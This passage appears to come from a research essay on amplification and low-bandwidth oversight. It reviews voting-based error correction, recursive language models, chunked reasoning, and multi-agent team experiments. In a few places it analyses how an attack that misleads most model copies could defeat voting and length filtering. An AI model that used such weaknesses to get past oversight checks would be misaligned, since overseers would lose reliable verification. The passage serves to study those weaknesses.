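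This step took 18 votes, far more than any other. The wrong replies put disk 13 in two different places in the new list, so they counted as two answers. When more votes were taken after the decision, the right answer's lead kept growing. Meyerson and colleagues couldn't explain why a few steps had much higher error rates than others that looked the same.

Suppose that 90% of the replies to some query share one mistake, so that p is 0.1. With a lead of three, the formula gives the wrong answer a 99.9% chance of winning, and requiring a bigger lead raises that chance. Voting finds the most common answer, whether or not it is right, so when a query misleads nearly every copy, as an attack does, the wrong answer will win. Exhaustive vetting can catch this, because a person who checks the answer can see that disk 14 isn't on top, regardless of how many copies say it is.

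MAKER's rule for discarding replies is a partial remedy. In one discarded reply, the model was looking for the only legal move that didn't involve the smallest disk. It considered moving disk 2 out from under disk 1, counted three legal moves instead of one, and kept repeating its reasoning until it reached the 2,048-token limit. Replies longer than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10% of the time.

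Such replies were too rare to affect the average error rate much, but discarding them clearly reduced shared mistakes. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two steps in the whole run. Without the length limit, this happened on many more steps, especially when a program tried to repair badly formatted replies instead of rejecting them. Discarding replies works only when confusion shows in their length or format, and an attack could produce a short, neatly formatted answer.

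Meyerson and colleagues also suggest rewording the prompt for each vote, or using different models. Rewording could help with a mistake like the one at step 10,241, if the mistake depends on the exact phrasing. It would help less against an argument that is persuasive in any wording. Using ten versions of each prompt would also add 3.3 bits to the size of the query space.

### Larger views for less regular tasks

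Few tasks are as regular as the Towers of Hanoi. In tests on more varied tasks, the model could read much more at a time, and none of the tests described below includes a count of distinct queries. Among model experiments, those with Lag systems come closest to having a counted query space, and in those the prompt supplied every answer.

Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system that resembles meta-execution in one important way: the main model doesn't receive the text it has to work on, only a fixed-size description that includes the text's length, its opening words and instructions for reaching the rest. The text is stored in a variable in a Python program. The model writes code that can search the text, look at parts of it, or send parts to other copies of the model and save their replies in new variables.

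These variables work much like pointers, but the other copies read the pieces they receive, and the main model decides how large those pieces are. The main model can also print parts of the text for itself, though the system cuts off long printouts. Its view is small at the start but can become long as its history grows.

Zhang and colleagues used GPT-5 as the main model and the smaller GPT-5-mini for the first level of calls to other copies. The scores below are out of 100:

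| Task | Length of text, in tokens | GPT-5 reading the text directly | Code, no calls to copies | One level of calls | Up to three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a collection of code | 23,000 to 4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Research questions across 1,000 documents | 6 to 11 million | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Labelling the entries in a long list and combining the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
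| Finding pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The research documents were too long for GPT-5 to read at once, so its score of zero there is not very informative. The task with pairs is more informative because its text fits easily in GPT-5's window of 272,000 tokens, yet the model almost completely failed when it read everything together. Splitting the text helped most on this task, where nearly every pair of entries could affect the answer.

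Deeper splitting didn't help every model. Qwen3-Coder, an open model, scored 48.0 on the labelling task with one level of calls and 32.0 with up to three. It often made errors in its code, and more levels of calls gave it more chances to make them. A group of low-bandwidth overseers would have many more than three levels, though its members wouldn't have to write Python.

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies a different design, in which the model sees only the context for its current subproblem at any moment. When it reaches a subproblem, it opens a fresh context, works there, and returns only the answer. This is similar to how an agent works in meta-execution, except that the model reads the answers as text instead of receiving them as unopened pointers.

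A model can also work with a small view without splitting the problem into subproblems. In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) had a model reason in chunks of 8,000 tokens. At the end of each chunk, their system deleted everything except the original question, about 100 tokens from the start of the reasoning, and the last 4,000 tokens, and the model continued from what remained. This method resembles Ought's programming relay.

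Ought's relay mostly failed, but Aghajohari and colleagues had better results with a language model. They used reinforcement learning to train a small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, on competition mathematics while deleting parts of its reasoning along the way. With up to 24,000 tokens of thinking in total, it matched or beat the same model trained to reason for 24,000 tokens without deletions. The model learned what to write down before a deletion without being told, because it was rewarded only when its final answer was right, whereas Ought's volunteers had little chance to practise.

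Chunks of 4,000 tokens, with 2,000 carried over, gave slightly worse results. Chunks of 2,000 tokens gave clearly worse ones, although the model still did better than before training. Larger models could work this way without special training, but two of them, GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 30B, needed chunks of 16,000 tokens to keep most of their usual performance.

Aghajohari and colleagues also tested the method on crosswords, a task they chose to try to make it fail. A solver has to remember every word filled in so far, and these can be too long to fit in the carried-over text. The models remained competitive but clearly ran into this limit. Mathematics may suit the method better because later steps often need only a few earlier results.

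All these chunks are much larger than a low-bandwidth query. At the 3.7 bits per token that Zhong, Sivan and colleagues measured for fiction, 8,000 tokens carry about 30,000 bits and 2,000 tokens carry about 7,400. Christiano's upper figure of 10³⁰ queries allows only 27 tokens per query. Performance was already falling when the models saw more than seventy times that many tokens, though these models worked alone and couldn't pass anything to another copy or keep it behind a pointer.

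### When splitting lowers scores

In the Towers of Hanoi experiment, people supplied the decomposition. Zhang and colleagues tested what happens when the model has to find one by itself. They used LongCoT-Mini, a set of hard problems made up of subproblems that depend on each other, and compared GPT-5.2 alone with GPT-5.2 in their recursive system. In a further version, the prompt also explained how to divide up the problems:

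| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, no hints | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |

Without hints, the recursive system did far better than GPT-5.2 alone in chess and logic, but far worse in mathematics and computer science. When people gave it hints about how to split the problems, it did better than GPT-5.2 alone in every subject. The hints raised its mathematics score from 5.6% to 32%, with no change to the model or its ability to call copies of itself. These problems are also unusually easy to split, because their designers built them out of separate parts.

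On the labelling task, Zhang and colleagues found that worked examples of splitting in the prompt improved GPT-5's results even when the examples were unrelated to the question. The model's first attempt at a split had a lasting effect, although it often recovered from a bad one.

Meyerson and colleagues tried another way to get a model to find its own decomposition. In a small follow-up experiment on multiplication, copies of gpt-4.1-mini proposed ways to break a problem into two simpler ones, and other copies voted on the proposals and the solutions. With enough votes, the system solved every problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with two six-digit numbers. This is encouraging, but people have known how to break up multiplication for centuries, and the model has presumably read many explanations of it.

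Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) made the largest comparison on tasks closer to ordinary work, in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. They tested single agents and four kinds of team, using nine models and six sets of tasks, with the same tools and roughly the same total computation. The agents' contexts had no small fixed limit, but team members saw one another's work only through messages, if at all, and each had less computation than a single agent.

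In financial analysis, a team with a coordinator raised the average score by 81%, from 0.349 to 0.631. One agent could look into regulatory filings while others followed different sources, and the coordinator combined what they found. In PlanCraft, a set of planning tasks in the game Minecraft, the same kind of team lowered the score from 0.568 to 0.282. Agents that worked separately, with no coordination, scored 0.170. On the other four sets of tasks, the effect of using a team ranged from a 35% loss to a 9% gain.

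One of the planning tasks was to make a wall from six blocks of diorite, a type of stone. A single agent looked up the recipe, put the blocks in place and made the wall. A team's coordinator split the same task into three jobs for three agents: researching the recipe, checking what materials were available, and crafting the wall. Only the crafting job was useful, because looking up the recipe takes a single step and every agent could already see the materials. The team spent much of its budget on messages about the other two jobs.

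The fixed budget makes this a harsher test than amplification, which allows a group far more calls than a single member. With more computation, the planning teams might have caught up. But Kim and colleagues also describe a problem caused by the splitting itself. A single agent has its whole history available at every step, while a team has to compress what it knows into messages and loses some of it. Smaller views would require more compression. Pointers to the full history would avoid part of the loss, but some agent would still have to work out which parts matter.

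Kim and colleagues found that using teams tended to lower performance once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks. Their model of team performance picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out cases, so the benefit of splitting seems to depend on measurable features of the task. However, it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, and two of the six task sets had just 20 tasks for each combination of language model and team.

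Larger teams may also become wasteful. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that, in tests on web development, token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents. With more agents, both tokens per agent and total tokens rose. An amplified group could need millions of calls, but most would be brief exchanges between a parent and the copies it asked, which should need much less coordination than agents building one website together. The measurements also cover only token use, so they don't show whether the larger teams built better websites.
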